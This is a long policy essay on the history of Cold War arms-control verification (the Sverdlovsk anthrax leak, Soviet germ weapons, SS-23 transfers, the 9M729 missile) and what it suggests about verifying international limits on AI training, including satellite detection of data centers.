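The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2011) still described verification as a missing part of the convention. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the convention, but in 1973 a Soviet general set up a network of institutes to continue weapons research in defiance of it, according to The Spectator (1993). This was probably the most serious Soviet violation of any arms control agreement. The United States suspected a program for years, but learned its true size only from people who had worked in it.

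### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow. People can catch anthrax through the skin, by eating infected meat or by inhaling spores, the dormant form of the bacterium. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, but American intelligence agencies came to blame spores from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

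The first clue came in October 1979, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how analysts later re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the defense minister had visited the city. The evidence had been in American files for months, but nobody had known to look for it.

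The evidence was also ambiguous. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, later learned that city officials had set up highway checkpoints to confiscate uninspected meat and that fire crews had washed buildings and trees. A government fighting a meat-borne outbreak could have done much the same. A CIA memorandum cited the military's near-exclusive control of the response as evidence of weapons work, but Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had taken little part in the medical measures.

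Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had doubted the American accusation when the CIA asked him to review it. The deaths had continued for nearly two months, and the agencies thought inhaled anthrax acted faster than that, so they supposed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten contaminated beef. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in the intelligence reports, which made him distrust the reports' sources. He had also helped investigate an American charge that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge proved unsubstantiated. In 1988 two Soviet physicians visited the United States and described 96 cases of anthrax, 79 of them intestinal. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

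He changed his mind after Russia let him bring a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a list of the dead, autopsy notes, gravestones and interviews with families. They mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April, and placed 57 of them in a strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers away.

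Airport records showed that the wind had blown along this line for most of Monday, April 2, but very rarely during the rest of the month. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19 that week, and the classes had begun that Monday. Tainted meat could not explain a pattern that followed one day's wind, and autopsy slides confirmed that victims had inhaled the spores. The agencies had been right about the cause, but they were probably wrong to think that tainted beef had caused a second group of later deaths. The team learned from experiments in the 1950s that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so inhalation could explain those deaths too.

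The map showed where and when the spores escaped, but not why the laboratory had them. Meselson estimated the release at between a few milligrams and a gram, which would fit the defensive research that the convention allowed, but American specialists insisted that pounds of spores had escaped. People from the Soviet program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter at an anthrax production plant. Their account supports the specialists' view of the laboratory's purpose, whatever the amount released.

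### What the defectors added

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He worked for Biopreparat, which Ken Alibek's *Biohazard* describes as a state pharmaceutical agency whose main job was to develop and produce germ weapons, at more than forty sites. Alibek had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief, and he reached the United States in 1992.

Western officials treated Pasechnik's information with caution at first because they knew little about him, according to The Guardian (2001). But it was enough for the British prime minister, John Major, to confront Gorbachev in 1991. Documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders had meanwhile debated how to maintain the cover-up and rejected Western protests.

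Pasechnik and Alibek could explain what the laboratories were for, which satellite images could not show. But defectors may exaggerate to please their hosts, and each knows only part of a secret program. Alibek's confirmation was valuable because he had held a more senior position, but it was not fully independent. Both men came from the same organization, and Alibek's questioners presumably knew what Pasechnik had said.

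Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, provided better confirmation after he became Russian president. In February 1992 he told President Bush that the American accusations were true, and that April he banned the program. Yeltsin said that the Soviet leadership had ordered the production facilities scrapped after the accident, but that the military had moved the work elsewhere. Some of it went to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. An American team went there in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent. Wampler and Blanton give the plant's estimated capacity as 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

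Visits to Russia were less conclusive. Under an agreement of September 1992, American and British officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a review by a State Department official, recounts that the department still judged in 2005 that Russia had an offensive program. In 2020 the department could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted everything it had inherited. Russia's defense ministry kept denying the Sverdlovsk accident, and a general told an interviewer in 1998 that professionals laughed at the story.

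The program had run for about 16 years, at dozens of sites, before Pasechnik left. This suggests that whistleblowers may not expose a secret AI project quickly.

### Why satellites saw so little

A germ weapons plant is harder to identify than a missile silo, which has no civilian use and changes the landscape when it is built. Germ weapons plants need fermenters, freezers, animal houses and filtered air, but so do vaccine plants. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine, and Biopreparat's pharmaceutical role gave its institutes a similar excuse for their buildings and supplies.

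Satellites could still help find suspicious sites. By October 1979 the CIA already suspected that there was a germ warfare installation in Sverdlovsk. But satellite photographs couldn't show what people were growing inside a building, and there was little outdoor activity to watch. Missile engineers had to fly their weapons across thousands of kilometers in view of American radars, while the Soviet military could test germ weapons in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea, which University of Maryland (2013) lists as the program's field test site.

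Even an inspector inside the laboratory could not have proved a violation by finding anthrax in a freezer, because the convention allows work on dangerous germs for protective purposes. The inspector would also have needed to know how much anthrax the laboratory was making and what it planned to do with it. The length of the second stage distinguished an SS-20 from an SS-25, but no similarly convenient physical difference separated permitted germ work from banned work.

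### The missiles in Eastern Europe

The INF Treaty had far stronger verification, but it covered only the missiles of the two countries that signed it. The treaty banned the SS-23, a mobile Soviet missile with a range of about 500 kilometers. By October 1989 the Soviet Union had destroyed all 239 SS-23s it had declared. In March 1990 East Germany, whose communist government had fallen, announced that it was destroying SS-23s too.

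American officials asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that they had sent missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria (Roanoke Times, 1990). The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) puts the total at 72, 24 for each country. Those 72 missiles and the 239 made 311 known SS-23s, so the 72 were 23 percent of the total.

Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, wrote in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that the United States had had "no inkling" of these SS-23 missiles. A Pentagon publication had put the Soviet inventory at just over 75, and American officials accepted the Soviet Union's figures when it declared 200 and then 239. In the argument over SS-20s, the CIA had taken a declaration higher than its own estimate as a sign of honesty. But a government can declare more than its opponent expects and still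 leave something out, as the SS-23s show.

Inspectors could not have found the missiles either, because their access in Eastern Europe covered Soviet bases and not those of the local armies.

Whether the transfers broke the treaty depends largely on the word "its". *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reproduces the American government's analysis. Articles I and V required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and Article VI banned production. Together, these rules prevented a party from giving missiles away after signing, because it had to destroy those it owned and could not make more. They did not clearly cover missiles it had already given away. The Soviet Union said it had made the transfers before it signed, and none of the three recipients was a party to the treaty.

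The United States concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith, but found only one probable violation, the failure to destroy some reentry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads) under the treaty's procedures. The Soviet Union had set them aside for its allies' missiles. Hyde, a harsh critic, also accepted that the transfers might not technically have broken the treaty.

It is therefore more accurate to say that the Soviet Union secretly used a gap in the treaty when it transferred the missiles. American negotiators had helped leave that gap open. Hafemeister, a former staff member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, quotes the committee's finding that the negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing missiles. Those missiles were public knowledge, however, and the Soviet Union complained about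 them without disclosing its own transfers.

Germany and the Czech Republic later destroyed their SS-23s. Bulgaria and Slovakia still had a few in 1997, but the United States had by then gotten the connecting sections they needed to carry nuclear warheads destroyed. All the missiles were gone by 2002, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

### The 9M729

The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended on May 31, 2001, but its missile ban had no end date. In the 2018 statement *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Coats said Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s.

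Russia disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile by using an exception in the INF Treaty. The ban covered only ground-launched missiles, so a party could test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Either flight alone could have been lawful, so American analysts had to establish that both involved the same missile.

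They needed several years. Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the sequence:

- 2008: Russia begins flight tests.
- Late 2011: the Obama administration tells Congress of its concerns.
- May 2013: American officials raise the missile with Russia.
- January 2014: they brief NATO allies.
- July 2014: the State Department publicly declares a violation.
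- December 2016: Russia begins deployment.

Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty, which the Senate was considering in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, answered that analysts had first thought the missile might be a permitted one for ships or aircraft. Her explanation fits the way Russia ran the tests, but it does not explain why the United States waited until 2013 to confront Russia after warning Congress in 2011.

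Russia denied everything at first and complained that the United States gave no details. After the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said it had never flown as far as 500 kilometers and could not do so. Russian officials said its longest flight, in September 2017, covered less than 480 kilometers. Coats said that Russia had refused to answer questions about the earlier flights from a fixed launcher. Outsiders cannot fully check the charge because the United States has not published its flight data, but if Russia had an innocent explanation for those flights, it had good reason to offer it.

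Russia also accused the United States of violations. It said, for example, that the missile defense launchers the United States had installed in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the Americans would show that the launchers could not do this. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Andrea Thompson, an American negotiator, said that looking at a missile would not show how far it could fly. This was a fair objection to a static display, because a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, weight and flight path. The same problem would have limited what inspectors could learn earlier.

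### Whether longer inspections would have helped

Continued inspections would probably not have caught the 9M729. Richter explains that short-notice teams could not inspect factories or the sites where the two sides had destroyed their missiles. Russia tested the 9M729 at Kapustin Yar, one of those former destruction sites. The permanent post at Votkinsk would not have helped, because the plant there assembled ballistic missiles and the 9M729 is a cruise missile. In July 1988 inspectors closed out the Sverdlovsk factory that had made an earlier banned cruise missile, and they had no right to return.

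Inspections would have made it risky for Russia to use its old listed bases, and American inspectors stationed in Russia might have made officials more cautious. But Russia could have put a new missile at an unlisted base. The decisive evidence came from tracking missile flights, which the United States could do without inspectors.

American intelligence detected this violation in time by the usual standard. Congress heard about it five years before the missile entered service, and Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that it would not give Russia a significant military advantage. The difficulty was deciding how to respond, because the treaty provided a commission for discussing disputes and a right to withdraw on six months' notice, but no agreed penalty short of withdrawal.

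The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without success. The United States imposed economic measures and began research on its own missile. In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers backed the American finding, so detection helped the allies act together, but Russia kept the missile. The United States suspended its participation in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on August 2. Russia later dropped its moratorium on such missiles and has been adding other types, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

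### The cases together

The table sorts the main cases by what later evidence showed, though some placements are judgment calls. It includes the Russian missile for comparison. The Sverdlovsk accident and the biological program appear separately because American officials were right about the accident but badly underestimated the program.

| Outcome | Case | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Late dismantling of old launchers, 1976 | Soviet admission the same year |
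| Correct detection | Krasnoyarsk radar | Soviet admission in 1989 |
| Correct detection | Anthrax release at Sverdlovsk | Yeltsin's admission and the map of victims |
| Correct detection | Minor INF breaches, such as two SS-12s left at a base | The Soviet Union corrected its practices |
| Correct detection, which Russia denies | 9M729 cruise missile | American tracking of flight tests |
| False alarm | Suspected new missile silos, 1973 | American intelligence identified them as control posts |
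| False alarm | "Yellow rain" | Later investigations did not support the charge |
| False alarm | A pattern of nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Better corrections for geology |
| Missed violation | Full scale of the biological weapons program | Defectors, Yeltsin and the visit to Stepnogorsk |
| Missed, though mostly a gap in the treaty | SS-23s in Eastern Europe | East German disclosure |
| Unresolved | SA-5 radar tests | The tests stopped, and their purpose remained unclear |
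| Unresolved | SS-25 as a second "new type" | Strong American case, but no published measurements |
| Unresolved | Encrypted test signals | The two sides never agreed on which signals the treaty protected |
| Unresolved | Alleged hidden SS-20s | None found, but inspectors could not search undeclared sites |

American agencies sometimes disagreed on such findings. Hafemeister, who worked on nuclear testing at the State Department, recalls that in 1987 they split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the test limit. The CIA was among those that thought it had not. Reagan broke the tie in favor of the accusation.

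The table cannot give a detection rate because it omits violations that nobody has discovered. Suppose a country commits ten violations and its rival detects four. If one more comes to light later and five stay secret, the recorded detection rate will be four out of five, or 80 percent, although the true rate is 40 percent. Counting minor breaches also raises the apparent rate, since the Soviet Union itself reported some of those under the INF Treaty.

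The two missed cases also came to light under unusual conditions. East Germany disclosed its SS-23s after its communist government fell, and much of the confirmation about the biological program came only after the Soviet Union broke up. If both governments had survived, the SS-23s might not be in the table, and Sverdlovsk might still be unresolved.

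## Why states refuse inspection, and how far AI resembles the Soviet case

Khrushchev refused inspections partly because they would have shown how weak the Soviet Union was. In 1987, American officials worried about what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a general theory on the worry that inspections reveal too much, and the theory has become a starting point for arguments about whether states could verify limits on AI.

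### Access that reassures and exposes

Military spending took about 2.2 percent of world output in 2016, so rivals could often gain by agreeing to arm less, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman think that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully account for this, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could open its territory until the other side was satisfied. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

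An agreement therefore has to give the monitoring state enough access to detect cheating. That access must not reveal so much about the other state that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

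Here *λ* is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects a program that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the other side can offer the cheater for complying. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the program.

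Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 10 percent. The monitoring state then needs at least a 44 percent chance of detection. If the other state can safely grant enough access for a chance of up to 60 percent, the two can agree on a level of access that gives a chance between those figures. If *λ* rises to 15 percent and nothing else changes, the monitoring state needs a 76 percent chance, which is more than the other state can safely allow, so they cannot agree.

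In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is cheating, however tempting cheating is. This result assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, as Weissenberger's model also implies.

Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programs also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials mistakenly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

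States can refuse inspection to hide weakness as well as strength. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might show that some of its stocks were dangerously low. The great powers were able to limit battleships between the world wars because spies could see the ships being built, so nobody had to admit inspectors.

The theory is harder to test where a government changes its mind. Coe and Vaynman attribute the INF Treaty partly to Soviet leaders concluding that their officers opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders' view of the danger of inspection had changed even though the missiles had not. A scholar could explain almost any treaty afterward by saying that the danger must have seemed small. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by using records of what officials thought during the talks. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic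 politics and argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

### How a technology affects the bargain

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), ask which technologies make the two requirements hardest to meet. They consider two factors. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, because inspectors need more access when the uses look alike. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because wider use means each visit exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. They applied these two criteria to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

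| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a range of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

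They call the last combination the "dead zone". Space technology entered it as satellites became more common and more versatile. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle included in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programs shared rockets and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked different from space rockets. Vaynman's article with Coe attributes the later success of SALT to better satellites, while the one with Volpe attributes it to the change in the missiles. Both probably mattered, since a clear photograph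 is of little use if a weapon looks like something harmless.

The combined theory fits three of the main Soviet cases:

- Missile silos had no civilian use and satellites could count them, so neither government had to admit inspectors.
- At Votkinsk the Americans needed access, but a measurement of one missile stage told them what they needed without revealing much about the SS-25.
- Biological laboratories used the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, so an inspector would have had to learn a great deal about lawful work, and governments never agreed on inspections.

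Vaynman and Volpe's argument fits chemical weapons less neatly. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores: military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, the armed forces have few uses for them, and civilian industry has many. Yet they put only biotechnology in the dead zone. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention provides for intrusive inspections, with limits that chemical companies sought in order to protect their trade secrets. A technology can therefore be widespread in the economy and still be open to inspection.

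### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to fail. They argue that military AI systems will look like civilian ones, and that an inspector who examined the code to tell them apart might learn about many other weapons and products.

This forecast is not tested by Coe and Vaynman's data, which cover complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components such as microprocessors. They also had in mind limits on military AI. If an agreement instead covered every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to determine whether a run was military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when governments could have banned all motor vehicles to prevent countries from building tanks. That would have meant giving up cars and trucks. Limits on large training runs would also sacrifice civilian benefits, though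 far fewer than a ban on AI.

Daley places large AI data centers between missile silos and biological laboratories. They are big, use a great deal of power, and depend on a few chip suppliers. But one data center may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and records of its chip use could reveal something about all of them.

A broader objection is that AI is not a weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed because AI, like other general-purpose technologies, has so many uses. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organization, says it is a "category error" to count and cap AI like missiles, because states are competing over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against counting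 AI systems, but a weaker one against counting chips, which are among the inputs the institute lists.

The nuclear comparison is nonetheless popular. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on it. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, and Chris LaRoche criticized it in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. But in the companion piece that proposes an exchange of experts, Panda and McKeon describe verification as one area where the analogy is useful.

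They also distinguish two models that AI researchers often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material inside a country stays in civilian use, while arms control treaties let states check one another's weapons. A US-China agreement on training runs would probably need elements of both, since each government would have to monitor companies at home and then convince the other that it had done so.

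### Baker's case for optimism

Baker gave an early and careful version of the optimistic argument in 2023. For AI training on thousands of specialized chips, Baker argued, preparation could reduce the main obstacles to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed.

Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the superpowers exchanged the locations of missile bases. Governments that accepted this could probably accept listing their data centers. A list does not show what the chips are doing, however. To check that, Baker relies on inspection methods that protect the user's data, but engineers still had to develop them.

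Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) returned to AI verification with more detailed options and a list of research problems. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged on December 1 in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were not ready to deploy. In David's view, governments that agreed to halt training now would most likely have to switch off data centers and use satellites and inspectors to check compliance.

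Cost is a smaller obstacle. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting data centers would be at or below what states accept for nuclear energy. Baker worried that governments would be less willing to pay because they gave AI security a low priority. That concern was reasonable in 2023, but in September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at the White House.

Baker's third obstacle is the lack of precedents and legal powers. Baker suggests starting with a limited system that can grow, as nuclear inspections did. International inspectors visited only research reactors at first, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. This history is accurate, but some of the growth was a response to failure, as when governments greatly strengthened nuclear inspections after Iraq nearly built a bomb in spite of them.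 With AI, governments might not act until after the failure they most needed to prevent.

Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the INF Treaty's, have had no known major failures. The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe are an awkward exception, although the treaty gave inspectors no right to look for them there.

### Whether better monitoring can make agreement harder

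Daley thinks progress in monitoring could make agreement harder. Even if a data center regularly reports only that its training runs are below the limit, the reports might reveal over time how often its owner runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures and data on power use and hiring, they might show when the owner's next model is due. A rival could also store the reports and analyze them later with better AI.

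A government that fears this will release less data, which will leave the other side less certain of compliance. Opponents of the agreement on that other side will use the doubt to demand more access, and the demand will make the first government more fearful.

Lawfare takes the opposite view. Human inspectors cannot forget what they see on a desk, but engineers can write inspection code that keeps only the answer it was meant to find, and both sides can examine that code beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a way to run jointly inspected code on private data from several organizations.

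This addresses the worry about inspectors' memories, but a rival could still draw conclusions from the answers themselves. The demonstration also involved only cooperating organizations, not a hostile government trying to defeat the system. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that they could do the same for a whole agreement.

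Soviet officials blocked the X-ray machine at Votkinsk partly because its images might reveal too much about the SS-25, but experts from both governments agreed on changes that made it acceptable. So the cycle Daley describes can be broken. It was easier to break at Votkinsk because the inspectors needed only the dimensions of one stage, which told them little even when combined with other information. The danger Daley identifies is real, but whether it prevents an agreement depends on how much each new tool reveals relative to the assurance it gives.

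### Technology or politics

The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, says countries agreed to nuclear limits largely because they had built the technology to verify them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes a similar case for AI. It reports that on July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

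Panda and McKeon regard domestic and international politics as the main obstacle to nuclear verification. The Soviet record mostly supports them. Satellites made the SALT agreements possible, but the INF inspectors worked largely with tape measures, scales and flashlights, and Khrushchev could have allowed inspections with those tools in 1963. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that both sides must be open to a bargain before the technical problem of sharing information safely matters.

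The technical work should not wait for a political opening, because the opening may be short and tools can take much longer to build. Daley cites an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He wants American and Chinese experts to test AI verification in much shorter cycles, before their governments commit to positions. The exchange that Panda and McKeon propose could serve the same purpose, much as the Joint Verification Experiment let American and Soviet scientists try a disputed method together.

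### Where AI differs from missiles

The Soviet state owned its missile factories, while private companies own much of the world's AI computing power. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes leading AI laboratories as able to change global security faster than governments can regulate them. Daley writes that laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers would carry out much of an agreement, and that each has different secrets to protect. Private companies can still be inspected, as the chemical industry and the Hercules plant in Utah show. But Hercules had stopped making the banned missile's motors, whereas an AI company would be opening its most valuable current business to inspectors.

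Thresholds based on compute also become outdated. A test of 150 kilotons was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a threshold that was right today would be eight times too high in three years. Some newer models also gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run. Negotiators could lower the threshold regularly, but it would then cover more data centers, including smaller ones, and each would hold secrets of its own.

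AI models are also easy to copy. INF Treaty inspectors could watch crews burn a missile and know that it was gone, but no inspector could confirm that every copy of an AI model had been destroyed, because a government can keep one on storage that fits in a suitcase. Daley concludes that finding a banned training run after it has ended, when the developer may already have copied the model, provides information but no warning. Monitoring would have to work while the run was in progress. Coe and Vaynman also assume in their model that a state that succeeds in arming will reveal its new strength in order to bargain with it, but a government with a secret AI model for cyberattacks might prefer to keep it hidden.

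The most serious difference is that a lead in AI might last. By the 1970s neither superpower could expect a few hundred extra missiles to free it from the threat of retaliation, so both could accept rough equality. If a country believes building a much more capable AI first will give it a permanent advantage, it has little reason to warn its rival of each step. Daley therefore treats the nuclear analogy as a guide to verification methods, not as evidence that the rivals want restraint.

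In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a decisive advantage does not rule out an agreement if monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing beyond compliance. But this assumes that the other side can offer the leader enough to make it stop, and it is hard to imagine what China or the United States could offer the other to give up permanent superiority. Parity may not be necessary for an agreement, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that negotiators should reconsider the assumption that they must preserve it. Vaynman and Volpe note, however, that China has seemed unwilling to consider nuclear arms control until it catches up with the United States. Much depends on what leaders believe about AI, because if neither side is sure that a lead would last, each may value knowing what the other is doing.

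### US-China talks in 2026

The two governments took a first step in that direction in September 2026. Before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) describes both governments' accounts of what followed. According to the American account, the presidents agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and to a communication channel for incidents. According to the vaguer Chinese account, the two countries could continue their dialogue and AI must stay under human control.

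Lonergan classifies these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and meant to reduce misunderstanding. As of early November 2026, they did not limit what either country could build and had no provisions for verification or enforcement.

An incident channel requires far less openness than an inspection, because each government decides what to report. It could still help with verification later. The INF Treaty's inspectors announced their visits over a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and an AI agreement would need a similar way to declare training runs and request access.

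## Finding data centers and tracing chips from outside

A government could begin to check compliance with limits on AI without sending anyone abroad. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos because silos were large, fixed and slow to build, and the biggest data centers are similar. The chips inside them come from a handful of factories, so a government could also try to account for every chip after it leaves the production line. An advisory brief from the United Nations (2025) recommends compute as a basis for verification for these reasons. Governments can find and restrict chips because they are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy.

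### What satellites can see

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and at a large site the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI, a research organization, catalogs AI data centers partly from commercial satellite images. Its *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

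Analysts can also estimate how much power a site can use from its cooling units, whose capacity rises with the number and size of their fans. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A local permit lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By standard industry conversions, that is 48,160 tons of cooling at 4,396 watts per ton, or about 212 megawatts.

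Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects four out of five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Analysts first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Seismologists had a similar problem when they applied a formula for Nevada's rock to explosions in Kazakhstan.

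A series of pictures can show when a site starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia, China, where workers began clearing land in October 2023. Only two of its three zones later had enough cooling for AI chips. In June 2025, colored smears on a picture of the first building showed that its cooling fans were turning. The following March, analysts saw water vapor above the towers. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with about 170 megawatts of computing equipment and an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents.

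In the 1970s the American government refused to release even blurred satellite pictures of Soviet weapons. Today private groups publish analyses of satellite images, such as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

In late November 2026 Epoch AI's catalog covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, drew 1,246 megawatts. On December 3 Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where companies often have to file building and air-quality permits that anyone can read. The catalog is therefore a poor guide to how much of China's compute outsiders could find.

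### Why small sites are hard to find

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked how small a data center would have to be for outsiders to miss it. (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip.) They sorted the measures in eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, then used equipment specifications and surveys of American buildings to work out what sites of different sizes would look like from outside.

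| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers serve only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Small air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

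A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers would look odd beside a building that small. The smallest site in the table would fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of Joshua Clymer's computer program for finding data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. If a government is trying to hide sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

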